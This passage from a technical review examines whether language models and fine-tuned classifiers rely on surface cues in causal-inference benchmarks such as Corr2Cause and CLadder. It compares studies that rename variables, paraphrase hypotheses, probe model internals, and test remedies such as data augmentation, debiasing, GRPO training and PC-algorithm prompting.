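| Misleading words | surfacearea | 2.9 | 5.6 | 35.7% |
| Random strings | mnbvcxza | 3.2 | 5.4 | 35.7% |

The average drops are small, even for names that should confuse a reader. Misleading words caused no larger drops than random strings, so there is little sign here that the models relied on what the names mean.

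The last column shows that, after renaming, the models failed around a third of the problems they had previously solved. With descriptive names, however, accuracy barely changed, so nearly as many answers must have gone from wrong to right. Each model attempted each version only once, so many of these changes could be ordinary variation between attempts.

Hao and colleagues tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a sample of only 100 problems. Its score dropped by 3.5 points with descriptive names and by 11.8 with random strings. The random-string result uses the 85 problems with valid answers to both versions, and it was the only statistically significant result of the four renaming results. The drop may reflect a real weakness, but the sample is too small to estimate its size well.

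The same study reports larger drops, with a median of about 10 points, for "kernel" rewrites. These change the mathematical setting and usually the answer while keeping the general plan of the proof, so they aren't paraphrases or renamings.

### Meaningful variables in causal questions

*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) reports the largest drops from renaming outside Corr2Cause. Yu and Zhou replaced meaningful words in causal questions with placeholders such as X1 and X2, and prompted fourteen models without fine-tuning or worked examples. Five of the models have 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, and the other nine have 70 billion or more.

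One of Yu and Zhou's three tests, CLadder, consists of yes-or-no questions that include the relevant probabilities. In one question, the alarm rings for 66% of people who drink coffee and 42% of people who don't, and the task is to determine whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring. Yu and Zhou replaced only the variable names in CLadder, but they replaced every noun in the other two tests, CRASS and e-CARE.

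| Test | Accuracy of smaller models | Drop | Accuracy of larger models | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, questions about interventions | 61.8% → 54.2% | 7.6 | 64.2% → 57.5% | 6.7 |
| CRASS | 74.8% → 47.8% | 27.0 | 91.6% → 62.0% | 29.6 |
| e-CARE | 68.3% → 57.2% | 11.1 | 81.1% → 63.0% | 18.1 |

(The smaller models' averages on CRASS and e-CARE leave out one model that gave the same answer to every question.)

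Yu and Zhou argue that the underlying task stays the same, so any drop must reflect reliance on the words. This is reasonable for CLadder, where the question still contains the numbers, but much less convincing for the other two tests, which depend on everyday knowledge. For example, a question might ask what would have happened if a glass had fallen on a pillow instead of a stone floor. Once X1, X2 and X3 replace "glass", "pillow" and "floor", even a perfect reasoner can't tell whether anything would break. A 30-point drop on CRASS is therefore poor evidence of a shortcut.

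The drop on CLadder is smaller but does seem to involve background knowledge. Among the five smaller models, replacing the words lowered average scores by 21 points on questions about vaccines and 12 on questions about smoking, but raised them by almost 9 on questions about water. A model can sometimes use background knowledge about vaccines to guess the answer without using the probabilities. But the results for individual topics varied a lot between models, so the ranking of topics is uncertain.

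CLadder also has a set of questions whose variables are invented words, and replacing those names made no difference on average. Yu and Zhou treat this as strong evidence that the meaning of the ordinary words explains the drop. But the models were already close to chance on these questions, and two of the five gave the same answer almost every time, so accuracy had little room to fall. The same problem affects the finding that renaming had no effect on CLadder's purely statistical questions, where average accuracy was 50.8% before the change and 51.2% after.

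Some of the renamed questions were also faulty. In the coffee example, the program replaced "drinking" in the question but left "drink" in the premise. The model had to decide whether "X2 coffee" makes the alarm more likely to ring, although the premise never mentions X2. In another of the three examples the paper prints, the original question asks about the chance of freckles, but the renamed version asks about the placeholder for a drug treatment. Errors like these would lower the score of a model that reasons correctly.

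Most of the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Yu and Zhou separately tested DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, and found drops of 3.2 points on CLadder, 15.7 on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE. These drops are smaller than the averages for the larger models, but about a fifth of R1's outputs contained no usable answer.

### Why the Corr2Cause drops are so large

The table below lists these results alongside those for Corr2Cause. The drops can't be ranked by size because the studies use different measures.

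| Study | Model type | What changed | Measure | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srikanth and colleagues | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on each task | Wording, by people | Drop in accuracy; consistency | About 2 to 5 points; 86% to 92% |
| Verma and colleagues | BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI | Wording, by a language model | Drop in accuracy; flip rate | −0.4 to 1.2 points; 8% to 10% |
| Verma and colleagues | GPT-3, prompted | Wording, by a language model | Drop in accuracy; flip rate | 1.8 points; 10% |
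| Arakelyan and colleagues | Six models, fine-tuned on MNLI | Wording of the hypothesis | Correct answers changed by at least one of five rewordings | 12.9% on MNLI; 23.7% on other datasets |
| Sanyal and colleagues | RoBERTa and T5, fine-tuned on logic puzzles | Form of a logical rule | F1 over original and altered puzzles together | Not reported as a drop |
| McKenna and colleagues | Three models, prompted | Connecting words in the premise; real names kept | How much likelier a false "entailed" is when the model thinks the hypothesis is true | 1.9 to 2.2 times |
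| Han and colleagues | Three models, prompted | People's names; number format | Answers that went from right to wrong | 18% to 27%; 40% to 63% |
| Hao and colleagues | Eighteen models, prompted | Arbitrary variable names | Average drop in accuracy | 0.8 to 3.2 points |
| Yu and Zhou | Fourteen models, prompted | Meaningful words, replaced by placeholders | Average drop in accuracy | 7 to 8 points on CLadder; 11 to 30 on the other tests |
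| Jin and colleagues (Corr2Cause) | Seventeen models, fine-tuned on the task | Sentence templates; arbitrary letters | Average drop in F1 | 26.5 points; 41.1 points |

Part of the difference comes from the measure, because valid items are rare in Corr2Cause, so F1 falls much further than accuracy. If half the items had been valid and RoBERTa-Large MNLI had made errors at the same rates, renaming would still have lowered its accuracy from about 98% to 79%.

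The choice of pretrained model can't explain the rest. Several of these studies used the large version of RoBERTa, which lost about 1 point of accuracy on the PaRTE paraphrases after fine-tuning on MNLI, but lost 24 points of F1 on changed templates after fine-tuning on Corr2Cause. The MNLI result also shows that fine-tuning doesn't always make a model this sensitive to wording.

Lack of variety in the training text is a plausible explanation, though still a conjecture. MNLI's many writers express the same relation in many ways, but Corr2Cause's training hypotheses always use "directly causes" for a direct cause, so a model can do well in training without learning that "directly affects" means the same thing. RobustLR's results fit this explanation, because its puzzles also use templates and models' near-perfect scores on them don't carry over well to altered rules.

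The small number of names may have a similar effect. A model can't learn from Corr2Cause's training data that Z could play the same role as A. The models that solved the Putnam problems weren't trained this narrowly, and they had probably seen a huge range of variable names during pretraining. This could explain why even replacing variable names with random strings lowered their scores by only about 3 points on average.

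The way the test sets change the text probably also matters. PaRTE contains more than a thousand different rewordings, which can make a classifier more or less likely to answer correctly. RoBERTa had 52 changes for the worse and 38 for the better, which nearly cancelled out. Corr2Cause applies the same few changes throughout the test, so a model that misreads one new template can make the same mistake on hundreds of items. The best models also started with so few errors that lucky changes could hardly improve their scores.

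None of these studies varied the training text while keeping the task, labels and model the same, so they can't show how much each explanation contributes.

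## Does a drop prove that the model was using a shortcut?

A drop is evidence that the model was using a shortcut, but it isn't proof. Jin and colleagues reasoned correctly that a model whose right answers depend on surface cues will fail when those cues change, but other faults can also make a model fail.

When the right answers stay the same, a drop shows that the model's rule depends on the wording or the names, but it doesn't show how. One model might rely on a surface cue instead of the premise, such as treating the phrase "for D" as a sign that a hypothesis is invalid. Another might work out the causal graph correctly from A, B and C but never have learned that Z can name a variable. Both score lower when the letters change, but they need different fixes.

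### Four other explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model used a surface cue | Errors lean towards the answer that the changed cue favours | Add or reverse the cue and change nothing else |
| The new wording changed the meaning | Good reasoners give the same "wrong" answers | Have people or a solver label the new items |
| The new names are unfamiliar | New letters hurt in any order | Compare new letters with shuffled old ones |
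| The model became more cautious | Correct and incorrect "yes" answers both become rarer | See whether valid items still score higher than invalid ones |
| The model reasons correctly but doesn't connect the new wording with the old | Errors disappear once it learns the new vocabulary | Teach the vocabulary without any causal problems, then retest |

A change of meaning can't explain the renaming results on Corr2Cause, since consistent renaming preserves every label, but it could explain some of the drop on the paraphrases. Someone who reads "A and B together cause some other variable(s)" strictly would reject all 121 valid collider items. If they got everything else right, their F1 would be 78.5, a drop of 21.5 points without any error in reasoning. The average drop for the fine-tuned models was 26.5. But Qwen3.5-27B, which Sun and colleagues gave instructions for the PC algorithm, did about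 as well on the paraphrased items as on the originals. The loose wording therefore probably explains only a small part of the fine-tuned models' drop.

Unfamiliar names are harder to rule out as a cause of the drop, because the Corr2Cause test changes the letters and their order together and has no version that only reorders the familiar letters.

A classifier gives each item a score and answers "yes" to those above a cutoff. Under the caution explanation, renaming lowers every score by the same amount, so the model would miss many valid items even though it still ranked them above the invalid ones. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random valid item scores higher than a random invalid one. This area would stay the same, and lowering the cutoff would restore the old F1.

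The published Corr2Cause results contain only final labels, but these are enough to rule out the possibility that RoBERTa-Large MNLI, the best fine-tuned model, only became more cautious after renaming. A more cautious model would accept fewer valid items and fewer invalid ones. This model accepted fewer valid items (207 instead of 333) but more invalid ones (61 instead of 28), so it must have become worse at ranking valid items above invalid ones. Greater caution alone could still explain the results for the ancestor and descendant relations, where accepted valid items fell from 59 to 15 and accepted invalid items from 4 to 2.

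The last explanation in the table is the most favorable to the model. To test it, one could train the classifier on simple pairs in which "A directly causes B" entails "A directly affects B", mixed with its old training data to preserve its performance on the original task. If its score on the paraphrased test then recovered, its causal inference was probably intact before the extra training. Training on ordinary Corr2Cause items in the new wording would not test this explanation, because the model could relearn the task from them.

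### Which way the errors go

The ten phrases that Jin and colleagues listed as suspicious are all associated with the label "invalid", even if the printed strengths are wrong. A model that rejected hypotheses because of these phrases should accept more once the phrases are gone. Under renaming, RoBERTa-Large MNLI instead accepted fewer, with its "yes" answers falling from 361 to 268. The number of valid hypotheses it missed rose from 9 to 135.

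The mismatch is clearest where the listed phrases occur. Six of the ten contain a letter, such as "for D but" and "A causes something", and all six appear only in the ancestor and descendant wordings. Renaming breaks these phrases, so the extra "yes" answers should appear in those two relations. But after renaming, the model said "yes" to only 10 of the 33 valid ancestor items and 1 invalid one. Across the two relations, it accepted 2 of 689 invalid items. False alarms did increase in the other four relations, whose wordings contain none of the six phrases.

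The simplest shortcut account, in which the model used the listed phrases to predict "invalid", doesn't fit the renaming result. It may still explain the errors on the paraphrased test set, because paraphrasing removes phrases like "a direct one". Nobody has published a breakdown of those errors.

The alphabetical order of the letters fits better as a cue. If the arrows follow that order, "C directly causes A" is never valid. *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* reports an F1 of 0 on Corr2Cause's "child" template, which hints that they do. The paper attributes the score to a lack of "No" labels, but this is probably a slip for "Yes" labels, since having no valid items would force F1 to 0. In the newer version of the dataset, this template seems always to name the later letter as the cause, so it would have no valid items if the arrows followed letter order.

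Reversing the alphabet would then make every valid hypothesis about one variable causing another put the later letter first. For example, "A directly causes C" would become "Z directly causes X". A model that had learned to reject hypotheses in that order would start rejecting valid ones.

Letter order can only be part of the explanation. Of the 126 valid items that the model newly missed, 77 are about one variable causing another. The other 49 are about colliders and confounders, for which the order of the two letters doesn't matter. The model also still accepted 101 of the 184 valid hypotheses that would now run backwards. Checking its individual answers would be a sharper test. If letter order matters, the new false alarms on direct causes should mostly be hypotheses that run forwards after renaming, such as "X directly causes Z".

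Memorization could also explain the drop. The model saw almost every six-variable test premise during training and may have learned which hypotheses go with which premise. A renamed premise would not match any it had memorized, and the model might then default to "no" because most of its training items were invalid. It would therefore miss valid items in all six relations, as it did. One could test this explanation by keeping some premises out of training altogether. If the model did much worse on those premises even with the original letters, memorization would be a good explanation.

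But unfamiliar letters could also explain the drop. They might even explain why performance fell most on indirect causes, if confirming an indirect cause requires keeping track of more variables. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the real one may be a mixture.

### A shortcut without a drop

A small drop doesn't prove that the model reasons soundly, either. A rule that accepts every collider hypothesis and rejects everything else gets the same F1 before and after renaming, without using the premise at all.

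On the paraphrase test, a version of the rule based on the word "collider" would accept nothing and score 0, even though it seems perfectly robust on the other test. A small drop is therefore reassuring only about the cues that the test changed.

RoBERTa-Large MNLI may be a milder case. Of the seventeen models, it had the smallest drop under renaming and the second largest under paraphrasing. This could be because it relied more on the wording of the templates than on the letters, but it may also have been unable to process the new phrases correctly.

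### Adding the cue instead of removing it

A test where the suspected cue points to a wrong answer gives better evidence than a drop in accuracy alone. A model that relies on the cue should give that wrong answer, while unfamiliar items can cause many kinds of error.

Friedman and colleagues did this for SNLI. They had a program learn a grammar for premise-hypothesis pairs without showing it the labels. The grammar lines up words that play the same role in both sentences, so it can represent a pattern like "the subject changes from man to woman". They then picked out the patterns that were most informative about the label.

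Next, they compared BERT's accuracy on validation items where a pattern pointed to the right label with its accuracy on exceptions, where the pattern didn't. When the subject changed to an opposite or rival, BERT got 96.9% of the items right if the answer was "contradiction" and 61.5% if it wasn't. BERT was less accurate on the exceptions for all twelve SNLI patterns they reported. But the exceptions might be harder for other reasons, and there are few of them. If the validation data has the same mix as the training data, it contains about 27 exceptions to the subject pattern.

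So they made new ones. Starting from items that BERT had classified correctly, they added a cue without making its usual label correct:

| Edit to the hypothesis | Edited hypothesis | Premise | Label the cue suggests | BERT gave that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the subject more general | A **person** smoking a cigarette. | A man is smoking at sunset. | Entailment | 21.8% |
| Add an opposite adjective to another noun | The dogs are playing with a **white** ball. | Two black dogs splash around on the beach. | Contradiction | 71.1% |
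| Add an adjective to the subject | A **sad** man is taking photos of a wedding. | A man taking photos of nature. | Neutral | 45.6% |

The percentages are averages over three training runs. The two lower rows are especially informative because both edits just add an adjective. If any extra word confused BERT, we would have no reason to expect "contradiction" in one case and "neutral" in the other, although the two edits also started from items with different labels. The rates are a little inflated because some items had several edits and counted as failures if BERT got any one of them wrong. The researchers also assigned the correct labels by rule, so a few may be debatable.

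A similar method can show that a model is not relying on a suspected shortcut. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took items that a classifier could label from part of the input, such as the hypothesis alone, and edited the rest so that a different label became correct. A full-input model that relied only on the unedited part should have kept its old answer, but the model they tested successfully used the new context. A follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), covered more tasks and datasets and found that some full-input models do rely on partial-input cues. These findings are compatible with those of Friedman and colleagues, because a model can use the premise and still give too much weight to a pair of opposite adjectives.

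Reversing a strong cue can push accuracy below chance. *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* gives an example with small models trained on causal chains such as "X causes Y. Y causes Z." Some were trained only on chains in which causes came before effects in the text. On fully reversed chains of six variables, two of these models got 13% and 20% of yes-or-no questions right, where guessing would get 50%. Models also trained on chains with randomly flipped causal directions got 91% to 98%. Unfamiliarity alone would tend to lower accuracy only to chance, so a score of 13% is strong evidence that the models relied on the order of mention.

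*CausalFlip* (2026) builds this idea into a benchmark of causal questions by making similarity in meaning point to the wrong answer. But reversing one cue can leave others that still work. Its designers found that language models could still exploit patterns in the questions' phrasing, so they added a second phrasing and balanced the two across the data.

### Would a different dataset reveal the shortcut?

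Researchers often test a model on another dataset for the same task instead of altering the original one. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, checked whether this reveals reliance on shortcuts in question answering. They took ten models trained on SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer is a stretch of a given passage, and ranked them by their scores on five other datasets.

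They also ranked the models by how much each relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. To measure this, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those a shortcut can solve and those it can't, and compared each model's accuracy on the two groups.

The rankings agreed well for some datasets and hardly at all for others. The values of Kendall's τ, which measures this agreement, imply that TriviaQA put about 90% of pairs of models in the same order as the shortcut ranking. NaturalQuestions did so for about 55% of pairs, little better than chance. Ordinary SQuAD validation scores did so for about 85%, so scores on a new dataset were sometimes a worse guide to the shortcut ranking than ordinary validation scores.

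One reason is that the other datasets often contain the same shortcuts. When Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large on TriviaQA, it relied on SQuAD's shortcuts almost five times as much as when they trained it on SQuAD. A cue that works in both datasets raises the score on both. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because TriviaQA was also the best dataset for exposing shortcuts. The study is also small, covering ten models and only shortcuts that were already known.

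A paraphrase or renaming test has an advantage here, since its designer at least knows which cues have changed.

### Looking inside the model

Examining the model's internal processing can also separate the explanations. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names in film reviews as cues with a known effect on the predicted label. They found that particular attention heads, the components that pass information between words, focused on the names and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. Switching these heads off reduced the effect of the shortcut, which is much more direct evidence of shortcut use than a lower score.

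Yu and Zhou had measured how much worse language models do when placeholders like X1 replace meaningful variable names. In *Vernier*, Yu (2026) used such methods to ask why this happens. Either the renamed question no longer gives the model the information it needs, or the information is still there and the model fails to use it. Yu favours the second explanation, which resembles the idea that a model reasons correctly but can't connect the new wording with the old.

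Yu used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. Yu ran the language model Qwen2.5-7B on the original and renamed versions of questions from CLadder, the test of causal questions with numbers. Yu then copied the state at the end of the original prompt, about 80% of the way through the network, into the renamed run. With this change, the model gave the same answer as it had to the original question 97% of the time, compared with 68.5% when the copied state came from an unrelated question.

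This shows that the state at that point largely determines the answer. It doesn't show that the renamed run contained the right answer, because the copied state came from the original run.

Yu's other main test was a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from the model's internal state. Yu trained it on original questions and applied it to renamed ones, where it identified the missing variable name, out of 12 categories, 48% of the time. After Yu fine-tuned the model on both versions of the questions, this rose to 69.5%. So renaming had not erased the story from the model's state. That isn't very surprising, since words like "ringing" remain in the prompt and hint at an alarm. The answer to a CLadder question also depends on its numbers, so the state can contain the information that the story is about an alarm without containing the answer. A probe for the correct answer would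 be a better test. If it worked on renamed questions that the model got wrong, that would show that the model's state contained the answer but the model didn't use it.

The best evidence for Yu's view may be the fine-tuned model's results on CRASS, a test of everyday "what if" questions that it had never trained on. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on renamed CRASS questions from 50.5% to 62.2%, so the model must previously have been failing to use something that was still in those questions. The fine-tuned model still did almost 25 points better on the original questions than on the renamed ones. Some of that gap probably reflects information that renaming removed, such as whether a glass fell on a pillow or a stone floor.

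On larger samples of CLadder, the gap before fine-tuning was small enough to be due to chance, so there may have been little to explain. The results also varied between model families, and in Phi-3, a smaller model, the internal measures barely changed. These were general-purpose models, so the findings don't transfer directly to a classifier fine-tuned on Corr2Cause.

Yu found that a single fixed adjustment to the model's internal states, fitted on 500 questions, failed to close the gap on the causal tests and sometimes lowered accuracy. Such an adjustment should have helped if the model had been misreading every placeholder in the same way.

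Lee and colleagues argue for treating interpretability as a form of evaluation. Two models can give identical answers for very different reasons, and benchmark scores don't reveal the difference. They argue that interpretability could, if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new behaviour. By their assessment, none of four common families of methods yet meets all three standards. They judge that probing clearly meets one and may meet the other two, while attention maps meet none.

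They illustrate one difficulty with a translation model in whose training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that responds to doctors also responds to men, so its behaviour on this data can't show which of the two it represents. Corr2Cause may pose the same problem. If the letters, the order in which the premise lists them and the direction of the arrows all agree in training, an internal feature that tracks one will track the others. To find out what the feature represents, researchers would need items in which these don't agree, such as premises with shuffled letters.

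With such items, someone could make a claim about Corr2Cause that meets Lee and colleagues' standards. The claim might be that a certain attention head rejects hypotheses whose cause comes later in the alphabet. If so, switching that head off should recover many of the direct and indirect causes that the model missed after renaming, but none of the colliders.

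## What makes models hold up better under rewording and renaming?

Developers can train a classifier in ways that make shortcuts less useful, or have a model work through explicit steps before it answers. Explicit steps have the best evidence on Corr2Cause, where Qwen3.5-27B performed about as well on the altered tests as on the original when given instructions for the PC algorithm. Most other improvements on Corr2Cause are reported only for the original test, so they may reflect better causal inference without greater robustness.

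### Varying the names and wording in training

The simplest remedy for a name cue is to rename the variables at random during training. Each time an item comes up, a program picks a new renaming. Because the program ignores the label when it picks the names, the names in the hypothesis no longer predict it:

P(valid | names in the hypothesis) = P(valid).

A rule such as "D never causes A" then stops working in training, so learning it no longer reduces the training loss. Memorising premises by their letters also becomes harder, because there are about 166 million ways to name six variables with single letters.

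Shuffling only the letters A to F would remove the alphabetical cue but would never show the model a Z. Random renaming leaves each variable's position in the premise's list unchanged, so a cue based on position would remain unless the program also shuffles the list.

Paraphrase augmentation adds reworded copies of the training items with the same labels. It can teach a model that "directly affects" means the same as "directly causes", but it doesn't remove cues that come from the meaning. Collider hypotheses are valid about twice as often as the average item, however they are worded, so a model could learn to favour several phrases instead of one. To prevent that, the training data would need the same share of valid items for every relation.

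Nobody appears to have published results for a Corr2Cause classifier fine-tuned on random names or varied templates. On other tasks, the benefit of such training carries over only partly to changes that weren't in the training data. For example, when McCoy and colleagues added HANS templates to BERT's training data, BERT learned nearly all of them, but its performance on held-out templates was uneven.

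The best recent evidence comes from Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*. They generated causal questions from random graphs and wrote each one in symbols, as code and as a story. Before training on these questions, the language model Qwen3-8B correctly answered 35.4% of them in symbols, 19.8% as stories and 16.1% as code, although the causal structures came from the same distribution.

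Fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on 5,000 questions in a single form raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points on that form and 7.6 points on the other two. With the same number of questions spread over all the forms and types of causal question, the average gain was 23.7 points. This supports the idea that varied text helps, though turning a question into code changes much more than its wording.

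After training on the full set of 66,603 questions, Qwen3-4B's score on Corr2Cause rose from 32.3 to 47.7, and Qwen3-8B's from 33.0 to 42.5. (The scores are presumably F1, since they would be very low accuracies for this test.) None of the training questions came from Corr2Cause, so what the models learned transferred to a new task. These scores are for the ordinary test, without rewording or renaming, and are far below those of models fine-tuned on Corr2Cause itself.

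Rewriting training data can also damage it. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) describes an audit of multiple-choice questions about code, where each wrong option was the right answer with one small change, such as "<" in place of ">". A general paraphrasing program might undo that change unnoticed, leaving the question with two right answers. So for code, the researchers only renamed variables and changed formatting and comments.

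Their design is also a good way to test whether a cue matters. They train one model on the original data and another, with the same training setup, on a copy in which they have rewritten every option by the same process, so that the right answer no longer stands out by its style. If the two models behave alike, the cue was in the original data but the first model probably didn't depend on it.

### Reducing the reward for a shortcut

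Debiasing methods usually keep the training text as it is and change how the model learns from it. Most rely on exceptions, which are training examples where the cue points to the wrong label. Exceptions have little influence in ordinary training because they are so rare. MNLI, for example, has only 261 exceptions to the word-overlap cue.

Some methods give the exceptions more weight. Interpolated Learning, from Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, blends them into the other examples instead:

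1. Train a small, weak model on the data. Such a model tends to rely on easy cues, so the examples it gets wrong count as exceptions and the rest as typical.
2. For each typical example, pick a random exception with the same label.
3. Mix the main model's internal representations of the two examples.
4. Train the main model to predict their shared label from the mixture.

If *f*(*x*) is the representation of an example *x*, the mixture is

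*z* = (1 − λ) *f*(*typical*) + λ *f*(*exception*),

where λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. At least half of the mixture therefore comes from the typical example. Suppose the typical example is an entailed pair with many shared words, and the exception is an entailed pair with few. The mixture still represents entailment, but word overlap is now a weaker guide to the label.

Korakakis and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI with this method and nine older ones. The table shows four of the ten methods, with accuracies averaged over five training seeds. The "different cue pattern" test appears to be HANS. Naik and colleagues wrote both the stress tests and the items ending in "and true is true".

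| Training method | MNLI | Different cue pattern | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.9% | 62.4% | 62.9% |
| GroupDRO (focuses on the worst-performing group of examples) | 84.3% | 72.5% | 63.1% |
| Product of experts (discounts what a biased model already predicts) | 83.8% | 69.7% | 61.9% |
| JTT (trains again with more weight on earlier errors) | 84.1% | 71.8% | 62.8% |
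| Interpolated Learning | 84.6% | 75.6% | 66.5% |

The nine older methods gained 7 to 10 points on the first altered test, but on the stress tests they scored from 1 point below ordinary fine-tuning to 0.2 points above it. Interpolated Learning gained 13.2 points on the first test but only 3.6 on the stress tests. It also raised accuracy from 68.7% to 71.5% on MNLI's part of GLUE-X, a collection of test data from other sources.

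These methods would probably do little for the name cues in Corr2Cause, because they work by giving more influence to exceptions. If the arrows always follow alphabetical order, the training data contains no exceptions to that cue, but random renaming creates them.

### Training a model to reason

Another approach is to train a language model to work out the answer in writing. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate worked solutions. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and training raises the probability of those that reach the right answer.

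Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, compared these approaches on numerical causal questions. For each question, the model must calculate an effect to four decimal places from a causal graph described in words and some probabilities. To discourage reliance on names, they gave some variables sensible names, some unrelated names, and the rest random four-letter strings.

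Each model was tested on the original questions, on rephrased copies, and on rephrased copies without the instruction naming the quantity to calculate. The drops in this table are calculated from the published accuracies. GRPO is the reinforcement learning method that did best overall.

| Base model | Rephrased: supervised | Rephrased: GRPO | No instruction: supervised | No instruction: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
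| Mistral-7B | 3.7 | 3.2 | 14.5 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 10.3 | 8.4 | 21.9 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.0 | 5.0 | 24.5 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7.8 | 5.6 | 30.5 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 2.2 | 8.1 | 21.8 | 4.5 |

Reinforcement learning with GRPO clearly helped when the instruction was missing. The supervised models seem to have relied on the instruction to choose a method, while the GRPO models could usually infer the calculation from the question. On rephrasing alone, GRPO's advantage was only one or two points for the four smaller models, and the largest model lost more accuracy with GRPO than with supervised training. These results don't show that reinforcement learning makes a model much less sensitive to paraphrase. GRPO's main benefit was higher starting accuracy, which for the 14-billion-parameter model was 93.5%, compared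 with 70.2% under supervised training.

Results on the rephrased test are also harder to interpret because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the new versions. Its accuracy was 8.2 points higher on them than on the originals, perhaps because the wording suited it.

The data may also contain errors. In the paper's worked example, the probability of high "appearance" is 0.4358 when traffic congestion is low and 0.0511 when it is high. The question is whether, for cases with low congestion, high congestion would have made high "appearance" more likely. High congestion would have made it less likely, but the answer key has "Yes", apparently because the formula subtracts in the opposite direction. If other questions have the same error, trained models could have scored higher partly by learning the dataset's convention, which would make their large lead over untrained models such as OpenAI's o3 (55.4%) harder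 to interpret.

*CausalFlip*, the benchmark in which similarity in meaning points to the wrong answer, compares training on answers with training on reasoning. Each pair of questions uses the same three events but has opposite answers, and one question from each pair is in the training data. For example, the model might train on whether umbrella sales cause traffic jams during monsoon season, then have to judge whether monsoon season causes both.

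The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B in three ways. The first used answers alone, and the second used written reasoning steps followed by the answer. The third began with all the steps, then gradually stopped training the model to reproduce them, starting with the earliest ones, to encourage it to do that part of the reasoning internally.

| Causal pattern | No fine-tuning | Answers only | Full steps | Steps gradually withdrawn |
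|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | 52.9% | 52.4% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| Chain | 61.2% | 63.9% | 69.0% | 75.7% |
| Collider | 62.9% | 65.5% | 85.6% | 84.9% |

Training on answers alone barely helped, and the model seems to have learned very little from it. The researchers attribute this to reliance on similarity in meaning, but a model that copied the answer to the most similar training question would score close to 0%, not 52% to 66%.

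The gains from reasoning steps are large, but some may come from facts the model learned about the test events in training rather than from better reasoning. The steps for a training question describe how its three events are related, for instance that there is no causal path from one to another, and the same fact helps answer the held-out question about those events. A test on entirely new events would remove this overlap.

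The researchers also put an irrelevant passage before the reasoning steps in the training examples. Average accuracy fell by 16.1 points for the model trained on full steps and by 9.2 points for the one whose steps were gradually removed. Training on written reasoning can therefore itself be sensitive to irrelevant text. However, this experiment changed the training examples, whereas a paraphrase test changes the questions a model is given after training.

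### Following the PC algorithm

A language model can also follow the PC algorithm, which it can do without any training on Corr2Cause. On the collider premise, where A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, the steps are:

1. **Link everything.** Start with A–B, A–C and B–C.
2. **Delete links.** A and B are independent, so delete A–B. This leaves A–C–B.
3. **Find colliders.** A and B both link to C but not to each other, and they were independent without holding C fixed. C must therefore be a collider, which gives A → C ← B.
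4. **Fill in forced directions.** No links are left without a direction, so there is nothing to do.

If A and B instead correlate but become independent once C is held fixed, step 2 still deletes the link A–B. Because C was needed to separate A from B, it can't be a collider, so the links A–C and C–B get no arrows.

The last step matters in larger systems. Suppose the first premise also includes a variable D that links only to C, and that A and D become independent once C is held fixed. An arrow from D to C would make C a collider between A and D, which step 3 has ruled out, so the link must run from C to D.

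If a model really follows the procedure, renaming should make no difference. A paraphrased hypothesis can only cause errors at the end, when the graph is finished.

*Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* turns the procedure into PC-SubQ, a method in which a model answers eight fixed questions in sequence. The model first gives the fully linked graph, then the links that remain after deletion. The next four questions deal with colliders. In the seventh, the model fills in forced directions, and in the eighth it decides whether the hypothesis is true of the resulting graph. Each prompt includes a few worked examples and, to keep it short, only the earlier answers it needs. Each item still takes 16 model calls, two per question.

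PC-SubQ gave a higher F1 than ordinary prompting for all five models that Sgouritsa and colleagues tried. On the 2,246-item test, F1 for Google's PaLM 2 rose from 30 with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning to 64 with PC-SubQ. Accuracy was close to 100% for systems of up to four variables but lower for five and six. Because the intermediate answers are visible, a person can also see where a mistake occurred. In one published example, the model built the right graph but treated an undirected link as an arrow when judging the hypothesis.

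In the original robustness test, Jin and colleagues trained classifiers on one set of names and phrases and then altered the test items. Sgouritsa and colleagues instead altered the names and phrases in the prompts' worked examples, so that these no longer matched the test items, which they left unchanged. They didn't train a model. PaLM 2's F1 didn't fall when the names differed, and fell only slightly when the wording did.

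This is encouraging, but it is a much less demanding test, because a handful of examples in a prompt gives a model far less opportunity to pick up a letter cue than some 200,000 training items. It is also unclear how much the altered wording differed from the test. One of the standard worked examples already uses "directly affects", the phrase from the Corr2Cause paraphrases, and so does the paper's breakdown of results by hypothesis.

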